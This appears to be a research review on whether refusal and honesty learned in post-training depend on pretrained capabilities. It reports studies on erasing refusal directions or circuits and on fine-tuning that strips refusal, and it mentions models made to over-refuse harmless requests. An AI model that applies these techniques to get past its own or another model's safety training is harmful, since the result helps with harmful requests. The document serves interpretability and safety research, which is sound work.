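# Whether safety behaviours learned late in training depend structurally on earlier capabilities

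## What structural dependence means and how it can be tested

Developers build a large language model in stages. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. In the process it acquires grammar, factual knowledge and skills such as arithmetic. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, a series of much shorter stages, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, answers questions and declines requests it classifies as harmful.

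Most of a model's safety behaviour is therefore learned late, when its abilities are already in place. How the two are connected is an open question. It matters in practice because anyone who has the weights of an openly released model can train it further, and very little further training can remove refusal. Safety is called load-bearing if the model's other abilities break down when it is lost, and detachable if they survive. Some researchers have proposed making safety load-bearing on purpose.

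### Where training teaches refusal and honesty

The Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate models from every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can see where the safety material enters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens that concentrates on mathematics, code and question answering, and a short stage that trains the model to handle long documents. Post-training has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

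Safety makes up a small part of this training. The 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, which reasons in writing before it answers, was trained on 2.27 million prompts in supervised fine-tuning, of which about 90,000 (4%) concern safety. In preference training, about 12,000 of 200,000 prompts do. The reinforcement learning data cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category.

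That small share has a large effect. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports the unsafe rate of successive Olmo 3 versions, meaning the share of answers that an automated judge marks as giving real help with a harmful request. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, the base model's rate was 39.0%. In the "Instruct" branch, which answers without written reasoning, the rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, and was 3.9% at the end of reinforcement learning.

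A base model may ramble or miss the point instead of refusing, so its 39.0% does not mean that it refused the other 61%. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) counted refusals directly in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by looking for phrases such as "I can't" at the start of an answer. A Llama base model produced them for 21% of harmful prompts, and a version with supervised fine-tuning for 99%. Refusal here means declining because a request is harmful, as distinct from a knowledge refusal, in which a model declines because it lacks the answer.

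Honesty is harder to place. It means reporting what the model internally represents as true, so a model that learned a wrong date and repeats it is mistaken but honest. Du and colleagues list truthfulness beside refusal among the aims of post-training. Yet the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data have a category for safety and none for honesty, and the knowledge a model reports when it answers honestly comes largely from pretraining.

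### Looking inside a model

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers the weights produce from a particular input. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, changes the weights, while rewording a question changes only the activations. A representation is the pattern of activations by which a model encodes something, such as that a request is harmful or that a statement is false.

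Many representations behave like directions in space. Suppose a model had two activations per request instead of several thousand, so that each request were a point on graph paper. Two harmful requests land at (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones at (1, 1) and (3, −1). The harmful pair averages (5, 4) and the harmless pair (2, 0). The direction is the difference between the averages:

direction = average(harmful) − average(harmless) = (5, 4) − (2, 0) = (3, 4)

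This arrow has length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). A request's position along the arrow is 0.6 times its first coordinate plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful requests score 6.4 and 6.0, and the harmless ones score 1.4 and 1.0. A rule that labels everything above 3.7 as harmful classifies all four correctly. This rule is a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read from the activations.

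A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, a limit that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. To show that the model uses it, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the activations while the model is running and observe what happens to the output. In the example, adding (3, 4) to the average harmless request moves it from (2, 0) to (5, 4), the position of the average harmful request. Erasing the direction means subtracting from every point the part that lies along the arrow, which moves both averages to (1.28, −0.96).

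*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested both interventions in 13 open chat models, using a direction computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests (one declined to list the health benefits of yoga), and erasing it made them comply with harmful ones. The attack success rate, the usual measure here, is the share of harmful test requests a model complies with, so lower is safer.

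Barez and colleagues point out that even if a single direction can switch refusal on and off, it may not be all of how a model represents refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, though these directions share a large component.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), for example, the "refusal circuit" is the set of attention heads and MLP blocks that implement refusal. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks transform it at each position.

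### Use, sharing and need

The statement that safety behaviours learned late in training "depend" on earlier capabilities conflates three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

One claim is that safety behaviours use existing capabilities. To refuse a request because it is harmful, a model must first recognise the harm, which it can learn to do from ordinary text. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers separated malicious from normal requests with over 95% accuracy and did about as well on base models as on safety-trained ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly connects a model's existing ability to recognise harm to refusal.

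Another claim is that safety shares parts with capabilities, so training one disturbs the other. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a small example, comparing two ways of teaching refusal by preference training. When trained on refusals written by people, in wording to which it gave low probability, the model refused too often and showed catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on what it had learned earlier. It learned to refuse unsafe requests without those side effects when trained on refusals it had generated itself. The disturbance therefore seems to have depended at least partly on how the model was taught to refuse.

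The remaining claim is that safety is load-bearing, meaning that capabilities depend on it and removing it damages them. This is the reverse of use, where safety depends on capabilities. Safety can use capabilities without being load-bearing, just as a smoke alarm runs on the house wiring but can be removed without turning off the lights.

Something close to that happens in Olmo 3. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining and survived post-training, while the refusal direction was mostly new. Erasing that direction cut the refusal rate from 0.25 to 0.00 but hardly moved the score for moral judgment (0.73 against 0.75). This is a modest test on its own, because the model refused so little to begin with, but the results of Arditi and colleagues also suggest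 that use can hold where need fails. With refusal erased, the largest Llama 3 model they tested scored 79.8 on a broad knowledge exam, against 79.9 before, and 90.8 on school mathematics, against 91.2.

Their models did score lower on one test, TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. The same Llama model fell from 61.8 to 59.5. Arditi and colleagues note that the test's questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. The score might have dropped because refusal and truthfulness share components, or just because the test partly measures the behaviour the researchers had removed.

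If removing one behaviour damages another, the second may need the first, or the two may only share part of the model. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, repeated the erasure in four models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. It removed refusal less reliably, and it typically lowered the models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. This loss could mean that reasoning needs refusal, but erasing a direction also erases anything else the model encodes along it, so the loss could equally mean that the two overlap. Telling these explanations apart takes more than one method of removal, because every method would hurt reasoning if it needed refusal, while a more careful method should do less damage if the two only overlap.

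### Four tests

Four kinds of experiment bear on these claims, and the claims differ in what they predict for each.

| Test | If safety uses capabilities | If safety shares parts with capabilities | If capabilities need safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a representation carry over from base model to assistant? | Yes, for what safety draws on, such as harm or truth | Safety directions overlap with those of other skills | No clear prediction |
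| Does ability survive when safety disappears? | Yes | In part, depending on the skill and the method | No, whatever the method |
| How few examples restore safety? | Few, if the model still recognises harm | Restoring safety may disturb other skills again | Lost skills return along with safety |
| Does safety last longer if training teaches it earlier? | No clear prediction | Probably, as later skills form around the same parts | Yes, since training that preserves skills must preserve safety |

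Du and colleagues show how to run the carry-over test. They computed directions in base models and tested them in the finished assistants. The direction for truth still worked, but the one for refusal mostly did not. A representation that fails this test may have vanished, or it may have moved. Reblitz-Richardson found that supervised fine-tuning rotated the moral representation in Olmo 3 by about 40 degrees, yet a probe could detect moral content perfectly at every stage.

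Testing whether abilities survive the loss of refusal requires a comparison model, because further training of any sort can wear down skills. Researchers should give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on data that do not affect refusal. Only the extra damage in the copy that lost its refusal counts as evidence that the abilities depend on refusal.

The reasoning behind the restoration test comes from *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). When fine-tuning seems to remove a skill, it may have deleted the skill, covered it with a thin transformation, which the paper calls a "wrapper", or strengthened some other skill in its place. A skill that comes back after a few training steps was probably covered over, since a deleted one would take about as long to relearn as it took to learn.

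The same logic applies to lost refusal, with two complications. First, the number of prompts can understate the amount of training. Latif and colleagues made a small reasoning model markedly safer with only 30 training prompts, but their method tested 30 slightly altered copies of the model in every round of training. Second, the speed of restoration is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a base model that never learned to refuse picks up refusal just as quickly from the same 30 prompts, then quick restoration is evidence that the model recognises harm, not that any of the old refusal remained.

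For the timing test, *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two copies of a partly trained model. They received 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text in the last window of pretraining, followed by identical post-training. The copy trained on safety text lost less refusal during preference training on all three refusal benchmarks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also cites previous work in which earlier safety training produced more robust models. However, one copy in the two-copy comparison saw more safety text than the other and also saw it sooner, so the effects of amount and timing can't be separated. Durability also wouldn't establish structural dependence, because a behaviour that is hard to remove can still be detachable if the model's skills stay intact after its removal.

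### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a model refuses 100% of harmful requests and scores 60 out of 100 on a programming test. Someone fine-tunes it until it refuses none of those requests, which is an attack success rate of 100%. Researchers then repeat the programming test and try to restore refusal with ten examples.

Suppose the programming score is still 60 and the ten examples restore refusal. Then safety was detachable, and what it depended on remains, either as the old refusal mechanism, now disconnected, or at least as the ability to recognise harm. Giving the base model the same ten examples would help distinguish these two possibilities.

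If the score is still 60 but the ten examples have no effect, safety was again detachable, but the fine-tuning did more than hide it. The natural next step is to test a probe for harmfulness. If the probe still works, the model has lost the link between recognising harm and refusing. If it fails, the model may no longer recognise harm.

A score of 20 with no restoration is the least informative result, because the fine-tuning may have damaged the model so badly that it cannot produce coherent answers, including refusals. Such a model may not give useful help with harmful requests either, so an attack success rate should be based on judging whole answers rather than counting those that lack an apology.

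In the remaining case, the programming score fell to 20 and the ten examples restored refusal, so the programming test has to be run again. If the score stays at 20, the fine-tuning damaged programming and refusal separately, or damaged parts that they shared. If it returns to 60 although none of the ten examples involved programming, and ten harmless examples unrelated to refusal do not have the same effect, that is real evidence that the skill needed the safety behaviour, or something restored along with it.

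## Refusal inside the model before and after post-training

How much removing refusal damages a model's other abilities should depend partly on how post-training produced it. Post-training might strengthen a way of refusing that the base model already has, in which case refusal could be closely tied to skills that formed alongside it. Or it might add a new mechanism to existing abilities, which should be easier to remove without damaging them. Researchers have found evidence for both since 2024, partly because they have used "refusal" to describe different measurements.

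### Early evidence from base models

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in chat models and asked, in an appendix, whether safety training had created it. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and their base models, then measured the cosine similarity between the activations and each chat model's refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction exists before safety training, which repurposes it for refusal.

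However, they did not intervene on the base models, so the result shows only a correlation. The direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so a base model that distinguished the two but had no tendency to refuse could show the same pattern.

Arditi and colleagues also assumed that base models do not refuse. Later in 2024, other researchers showed that they do. These researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base and assistant versions of three models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the assistants refused 90%. In Qwen and Gemma, the assistant's refusal direction also worked in the base model. Adding it raised refusal of harmful requests above 88%, and erasing it nearly eliminated refusal. Du and colleagues later built on the finding that base models refuse.

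LLaMA 1 was the exception. Its base model refused about half of the requests, but erasing the direction did not stop the refusals. These were short and blunt, while the assistant version's refusals were long and moralising. When the researchers pushed the base model towards refusal, it often responded that it did not understand the request or could not help.

The exception matters because LLaMA 1 was trained on web pages collected before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The training data for newer base models probably includes a good deal of text written by AI assistants, including their refusals, and some developers add such text on purpose. Qwen2's developers, for instance, used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining data and mixed in examples of instructions and answers. A base model trained on such text has already had a little of the training that post-training is supposed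 to supply.

Assistant-written text in the training data can't explain every refusal by a base model. LLaMA 1 refused often, though its training data contained no ChatGPT output, and Pythia, an older model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests. People often decline to help each other online, so a model can learn to predict refusals from ordinary writing. But assistant-written text may well explain why refusal had the same internal form in the newer base models as in the finished assistants.

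### Moving the direction from base model to assistant

If post-training only strengthens the base model's refusal, then erasing the base model's refusal direction should stop the assistant from refusing. Du and colleagues tested this in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's finished assistant, and a version that other developers had trained with supervised fine-tuning only. They computed a refusal direction in each version, then erased it on 100 harmful prompts and added it on 100 harmless ones. The table gives the share of answers that opened with a refusal phrase.

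| Intervention | Base model | Fine-tuned only | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, no intervention | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Erase the base model's direction | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Erase the fine-tuned model's direction | – | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Erase the assistant's direction | – | – | 0.01 |
| Harmless prompts, no intervention | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Add the base model's direction | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
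| Add the fine-tuned model's direction | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Add the assistant's direction | – | – | 1.00 |

Erasing the assistant's own direction nearly eliminated its refusals, while erasing the base model's direction barely changed them. The base model's direction transferred only partly to the fine-tuned version. Adding it made that version refuse 85% of harmless prompts, but erasing it did not affect refusals of harmful ones. Du and colleagues suspect that this version was already prone to refuse, so it took little to make it do so.

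The base model's direction might also be a poor estimate. The method computes a candidate direction for each layer and each of several positions in the text, then keeps the one that best switches refusal on and off. The base model refuses only 21% of harmful prompts, which gives the method little basis for choosing among the candidates. Removing the chosen direction barely reduced refusal even in the base model, where the score fell from 0.21 to 0.17. The direction also came from a different position in the text than the assistant's did, so some of the mismatch may be due to that difference. Still, the direction carried some signal, since adding it made the base model refuse 59% of harmless prompts.

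Du and colleagues' results on the other two models are inconclusive. In Gemma 2, erasing the base model's direction lowered the assistant's refusal score only from 0.98 to 0.87. In the small Qwen 1.5 model, it lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.13, close to the 0.04 reached by erasing the assistant's own direction. Du and colleagues count both as failed transfers, which seems too strict for Qwen. Gemma is more puzzling, because the 2024 experiments had shown that the assistant's direction works in the Gemma base model. Transfer there seems to run from assistant to base but not back. Perhaps the base model can already refuse when its activations are pushed along the assistant's direction, but harmful requests don't yet push them far enough.

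Reblitz-Richardson tested the noise explanation more directly, in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. He repeatedly split 800 prompts into halves and computed the refusal direction from each half, since a noisy estimate would change from half to half. The estimates agreed almost perfectly in both the base model and the assistant (a reliability of 0.99), yet the base model's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the assistant's. Correcting for noise raised that figure only to 0.156, so the two directions do differ, at least in Olmo 3.

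### Refusal circuits in base models

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for a refusal circuit rather than a direction. They attached an on/off switch to every neuron in the MLP blocks and left the model's weights unchanged. An optimiser then used the switches to select a set of neurons, with three aims: the model should refuse harmful requests when only those neurons are on, it should comply with such requests when only those neurons are off, and the set should be as small as possible.

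In Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the search selected less than 1% of the neurons. The intact models refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests from a set not used in the search. The selected neurons refused all of these requests, and the rest of the model refused none.

Yu and colleagues also switched off the circuit in the otherwise intact models and, for comparison, switched off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The figures are percentages on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

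| Model | Refusal: intact | Circuit off | Random neurons off | Attack success: intact | Circuit off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.4 | 0.0 | 37.7 | 48.4 | 91.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.0 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 32.7 | 88.7 | 64.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.9 | 0.6 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 88.1 | 35.2 |

Disabling the circuit reduced refusal far more than disabling random neurons, which is good evidence that these models depend on the circuit to refuse. Qwen's refusals were fragile, though, since even disabling random neurons eliminated nearly two thirds of them. The Mistral row also provides little evidence about base models, because the appendix lists the model in this experiment as the instruction-tuned version. The two remaining models date from well after ChatGPT, so the objection about assistant-written text applies to them too.

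The result for the isolated circuit is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues report it only for harmful requests, and a set of neurons that answered every request with an apology would also score 100%. The search covered only MLP neurons, so every attention head kept working, and any recognition of harm could have come from the heads. An optimiser choosing among hundreds of thousands of neurons may also be able to assemble a circuit that refuses but that the model does not normally use. Running the same search for a behaviour the base model never shows would reveal how easily that happens.

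Yu and colleagues followed refusal through post-training by fine-tuning the Llama 3 base model on refusals and repeating their circuit search at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell gradually from 0.98 to 0.78 over 20 checkpoints, and the circuits found after several steps of training had an overlap of about 0.60 with the base model's. Yu and colleagues conclude that refusal begins in the base model's circuit and gradually changes.

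However, independent searches on the same checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 0.26. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 41% of their neurons. That is far more than expected by chance, but it means that a model contains several sets of neurons that can produce refusals. The much higher overlap between checkpoints must therefore be partly due to where each search started. That higher overlap shows that a circuit similar to the old one still works after some safety training, but not whether the model mainly relies on it.

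Yu and colleagues then restricted safety training to the circuit found beforehand. After supervised fine-tuning of that circuit, the attack success rate of Llama 3 averaged 5.5%, compared with 20.3% when they trained an equal number of random neurons. The base model's circuit is evidently a good place to install refusal. They also suggest that ordinary safety training harms other skills because its changes extend beyond the refusal circuit, but their random-neuron control counts against this because it preserved skills about as well. Llama 3 scored 49.1% on school mathematics after training random neurons, 48.9% after training the circuit, and 45.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Changing only a few neurons seems to have protected the skill, regardless of which neurons were changed.

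### A mostly new direction in Olmo 3

Reblitz-Richardson reached an apparently opposite conclusion after comparing the Olmo 3 assistant's refusal direction with the one computed the same way from the base model.

The refusal directions before and after post-training have a cosine similarity of 0.155, which corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, close to a right angle. This similarity is still higher than expected by chance, since 95% of random directions with the same statistical spread as the model's activations scored below 0.070. For comparison, the moral representation the model formed early in pretraining had a similarity of 0.999 to its form at the end of pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson calls the base model's refusal direction a weak precursor.

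The precursor also did not develop into the assistant's direction as pretraining went on. Across 13 late checkpoints, its similarity to its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while its similarity to the assistant's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Unlike the precursor, the assistant's direction lies where the model's activations otherwise vary very little. Post-training appears to have put the refusal signal in a part of the activation space that was mostly unused.

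Erasing a direction at 81 degrees to the assistant's refusal direction would leave the assistant's direction with about 99% of its length, so if Llama 3.1 resembles Olmo 3, we would expect the failed transfer that Du and colleagues found. But a small overlap can be easy to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful and harmless requests lie 20 units apart in a base model. With a similarity of 0.155, they would lie 20 × 0.155 = 3.1 units apart along the assistant's direction. If individual requests scattered by only half a unit along it, that gap would separate the two groups almost perfectly. So a base model's activations can differ between harmful and harmless requests along the assistant's refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues observed, even if most of the difference lies in other directions.

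### Where the two accounts conflict

The findings of Yu and colleagues and of Reblitz-Richardson are closer than their conclusions suggest. Yu and colleagues describe the refusal circuits of base models as weak, and Reblitz-Richardson finds a weak precursor rather than none. They differ mainly in what they count as the mechanism of refusal. Yu and colleagues look for neurons that can produce a refusal, while Reblitz-Richardson looks for the signal, just before the answer begins, that determines whether the model refuses.

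Base models' training text contains many refusals, and the models can write refusals themselves, sometimes in response to harmful requests. Post-training could build a new rule for when to refuse and connect it to that earlier ability. In that case, both papers' findings would be correct for the part each measured.

Yu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson may still disagree about how much the finished assistant relies on the base model's circuit. Yu and colleagues hold that refusal originates in that circuit, while Reblitz-Richardson calls the refusal signal substantially a product of post-training. Switching off the circuit in the finished assistant would test this directly. If the assistant stopped refusing, while random damage of the same size had little effect, refusal would still depend on neurons that already produced it before post-training. If the assistant kept refusing, post-training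 would have created a way to refuse without those neurons. Using the same model would also help, because Yu and colleagues studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral, while the history of the refusal direction comes from Olmo 3 alone.

The evidence so far suggests that modern base models have some ability to refuse and that post-training uses at least part of it. But the signal that controls refusal after post-training seems to be mostly new in Olmo 3, and probably in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The small Qwen model is a likely exception.

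### How the training method changes the circuit

The effect of post-training inside the model depends on the method used. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three ways of teaching refusal to the base versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The first is plain supervised fine-tuning. The second is supervised fine-tuning on examples that explain why the request is safe or harmful before answering it. The third is ORPO, a form of preference training. Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same 20,000 prompts, but ORPO needed paired answers and used a different set of 11,179, so differences between ORPO and the others may partly reflect the data.

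On one set of harmful requests, many of them disguised, the Llama base model had an attack success rate of 65.5%. The rate fell to 34.3% with plain fine-tuning, 6.7% with added reasoning and 1.2% with ORPO. Plain fine-tuning also made Llama refuse 59.6% of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, compared with 42.8% after training with reasoning and 34.4% after ORPO.

Every method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods, which fits the view that post-training builds much of the refusal direction. In all three models, the directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless requests peaked in the middle or later layers after plain fine-tuning or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with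 reasoning.

To find which components affected refusal, the researchers ran a model on a harmful request and replaced one component's output with its output on a harmless request. They then measured how far this moved the model from refusing towards complying, on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. A negative score means the component had been suppressing refusal. In Llama with plain fine-tuning, the strongest effect came from a single attention head, which suppressed refusal (−0.33). After training with reasoning, an MLP block in the last layer had the strongest effect (+0.90), and after ORPO the effect was spread over many MLP blocks. In Gemma, all components contributed fairly evenly after plain fine-tuning or ORPO, but unevenly after training with reasoning. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the strongest effect with every method.

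Some details of the circuit may not hold up. When the researchers resampled their prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma was stable after training with reasoning (a correlation of 0.93) but not after plain fine-tuning (0.45) or ORPO (0.39). They also trained only one size of each model. The broader finding, that method and base model both affect the circuit, is safer to rely on than any particular map of it. That finding is also a reason for caution about Du and colleagues' comparison in Llama 3.1, because the fine-tuned model and the finished assistant came from different developers using different data and methods. Some of the difference between the two models' directions may come from those choices rather than from how far along post-training was.

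### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Distinguishing between recognising harm and deciding to refuse clears up much of the confusion about whether refusal exists before post-training. A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, and it can refuse a request that it does not represent as harmful.

The usual way of computing a refusal direction compares harmful with harmless requests. In a well-trained assistant, these differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them, so the resulting direction mixes harm with refusal. In GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson computed a harm direction and a refusal direction at the end of the user's request and found them almost identical, with a similarity of 0.977. He warns that this is close to a tautology, since he built both from overlapping sets of requests. The harm direction had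 a similarity of only 0.16 to the refusal direction further along, where the model is about to answer. What Arditi and colleagues saw in base models may therefore have been recognition of harm, which pretraining teaches, rather than anything specific to refusal.

Behavioural tests also separate recognising a harmful request from refusing it. Reblitz-Richardson gave the Olmo 3 assistant similarly worded requests that ranged in five steps from innocent to criminal, for example from planning a household budget to laundering money. The assistant refused only about 17% of requests at the criminal end, although a probe could detect moral content in its activations perfectly. In GPT-OSS, he kept the request the same and changed the decision by writing the start of the model's reasoning. The model refused in 7 of 7 cases when this text described a harmless request as dangerous, and complied in 6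 of 10 when it excused a harmful one. The samples are small, and the inserted text may have changed what the model recognised as well as what it decided.

He then tested which of the things a model represents feed into refusal, using 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. He copied only the part of the activations that lay along a chosen set of moral directions from one request in a pair to the other, and measured what fraction of the effect of copying the full activations this reproduced. As he widened the set from 1 direction to 16, the fraction for the moral judgment signal rose from 0.05 to 0.66. The fraction for the refusal signal reached 0.27 with 3 directions and then stopped growing. A single direction for harm reproduced about as much of the effect on refusal, at 0.33.

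Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on a narrow sense of harm and ignores most of the model's moral knowledge. The levelling off appeared in two separate batches of requests, but the evidence for the contrast with moral judgment is weaker. The one confidence interval he computed for the difference includes zero, and he estimates that resolving it would have taken about 140 pairs. With a score of 0.33, the harm direction also leaves two thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained, so other features of the requests, possibly including their wording, must matter a good deal.

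*Beyond Shallow Alignment* looks for the same separation across layers. It takes recognition to happen in the layers where harmful and harmless requests differ most, and refusal to be carried out in the layers where swapping activations most affects the answer. In the Qwen model trained with plain fine-tuning, a push towards refusal cut the attack success rate by 28.2 percentage points when applied in the recognition layers and by 10.8 when applied in the others. However, the push in the recognition layers also ruined the model's score on a knowledge test, so some of the apparent safety gain may have come from the model no longer giving useful answers to anything. In the Qwen model trained with reasoning, the two sets of layers coincided.

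If recognition comes from pretraining and only the decision is new, removing the decision should leave recognition and moral judgment intact, as it did in Olmo 3. In Llama 3.1, however, the two were harder to separate. Copying activations along the broad set of moral directions affected refusal about as much as moral judgment (0.85 and 0.79), while copying along the harm direction alone gave 0.59. Reblitz-Richardson also found that erasing refusal from Llama lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, while erasing random directions left it at about 0.75. The random directions serve as a control, which most reports of such damage lack, so the loss is specific to the refusal direction. Moral judgment in Llama may depend on refusal, or the two may only share a direction.

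The steering experiments in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* support the same conclusion. A moderate push towards refusal cut its fine-tuned Llama's score on a knowledge test from 35.5% to 16.5%, and a push twice as strong cut it to zero, while Gemma's score stayed between 53% and 55%. The same nominal push may disturb one model more than another, so this is weaker evidence than the erasure experiment, which had a random control. But the two Llama models had the same base model and different post-training, so pretraining may help determine how entangled refusal becomes with other abilities.

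## What honesty and character training build on

Post-training seems to create most of the signal that controls refusal, but an assistant's representation of truth comes almost unchanged from the base model.

### Truth in the base model and the assistant

Du and colleagues tested truth much as they tested refusal. They had versions of Llama 3.1 8B label short statements, such as "Seattle is in France", as true or false, giving four worked examples before each one.

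Researchers computed a truth direction in the base model from five sets of statements, then tested it as a probe on a sixth set in the finished assistant. On statements about cities, the base model's probe classified 95.91% correctly, compared with 94.65% for a probe computed in the assistant. Across six tests, the two probes never differed by more than 4 percentage points, and each did better on three. The base model's direction also steered the assistant's answers. On a scale where 1 means complete confidence in the opposite answer, its effect ranged from 0.66 to 0.90, always within 0.04 of the effect of the assistant's own direction.

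Factual knowledge also carried over from the base model to the assistant. Du and colleagues mapped which layers and words affected each model's true-or-false answers, and the models' maps had a correlation of at least 0.98. Copying activations from the base model into the assistant almost always transferred the relevant fact, but copying them the other way often failed. Post-training apparently added new ways of representing knowledge while the old ones kept working.

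None of this shows that the assistant inherited a habit of reporting the truth. In these experiments the model labels statements after seeing how to do it, and nothing encourages false answers. A base model also needs to represent truth to predict dishonest text. For example, representing which claims in a swindler's sales pitch are false helps it continue the pitch. It can therefore use the same representation to produce honest and dishonest answers.

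This makes the contrast with refusal less sharp than it looks. A model's representation of truth corresponds to its representation of harm, which base models also have. The refusal direction would correspond to a direction that determines whether a model reports what it represents as true, and the truth experiments did not look for one.

### Training a model to say false things

If honesty is a habit built on an earlier representation of truth, training a model to say false things should change its answers but not the representation. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They measured how Llama 3.3 70B represented false claims that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light.

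The study compared two ways of teaching a model a character. In the first, the model imitated 300 answers written in the character's voice. In the second, called character training, the model learned to prefer answers that fit a short description of the character's voice and worldview, then trained on text in which the character reflects on itself. For comparison, the study also tested a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

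The table's probe score is 0 for the average false statement and 1 for the average true one. The last two columns show how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged and how often it reasoned from it when answering a further question.

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
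| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Imitation changed what the model said but left its representation of truth nearly intact. Character training had a much larger effect on behaviour and a modest one on the representation. Emergent misalignment had the largest effect, and it also rotated the truth direction by roughly 55 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.58). Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, and found that the original probe gave equal or larger shifts for emergent misalignment than the new probes did.

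The rows are not strictly comparable, because the +0.28 figure comes from claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the other two come from outdated beliefs. However, the smaller Qwen 3 8B also showed the same order, with shifts of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15. The truth representation seems to survive light training to say false things, but it may not survive every kind of training.

Speaking as Darwin is also different from lying. A direct test would be to train a model to give, in its own voice, answers it represents as false, check the probe, and then count how many examples it takes to restore honest answers.

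### Declining for lack of knowledge

Part of honesty is admitting ignorance. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same mechanism to refuse questions they can't answer as they do to refuse harmful requests. They built 213 groups of four similar prompts. In each group, one prompt is about something unknowable or invented, one is a request for something harmful or private, and the other two are versions of these that the model should answer. They tested three assistants, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and a copy of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

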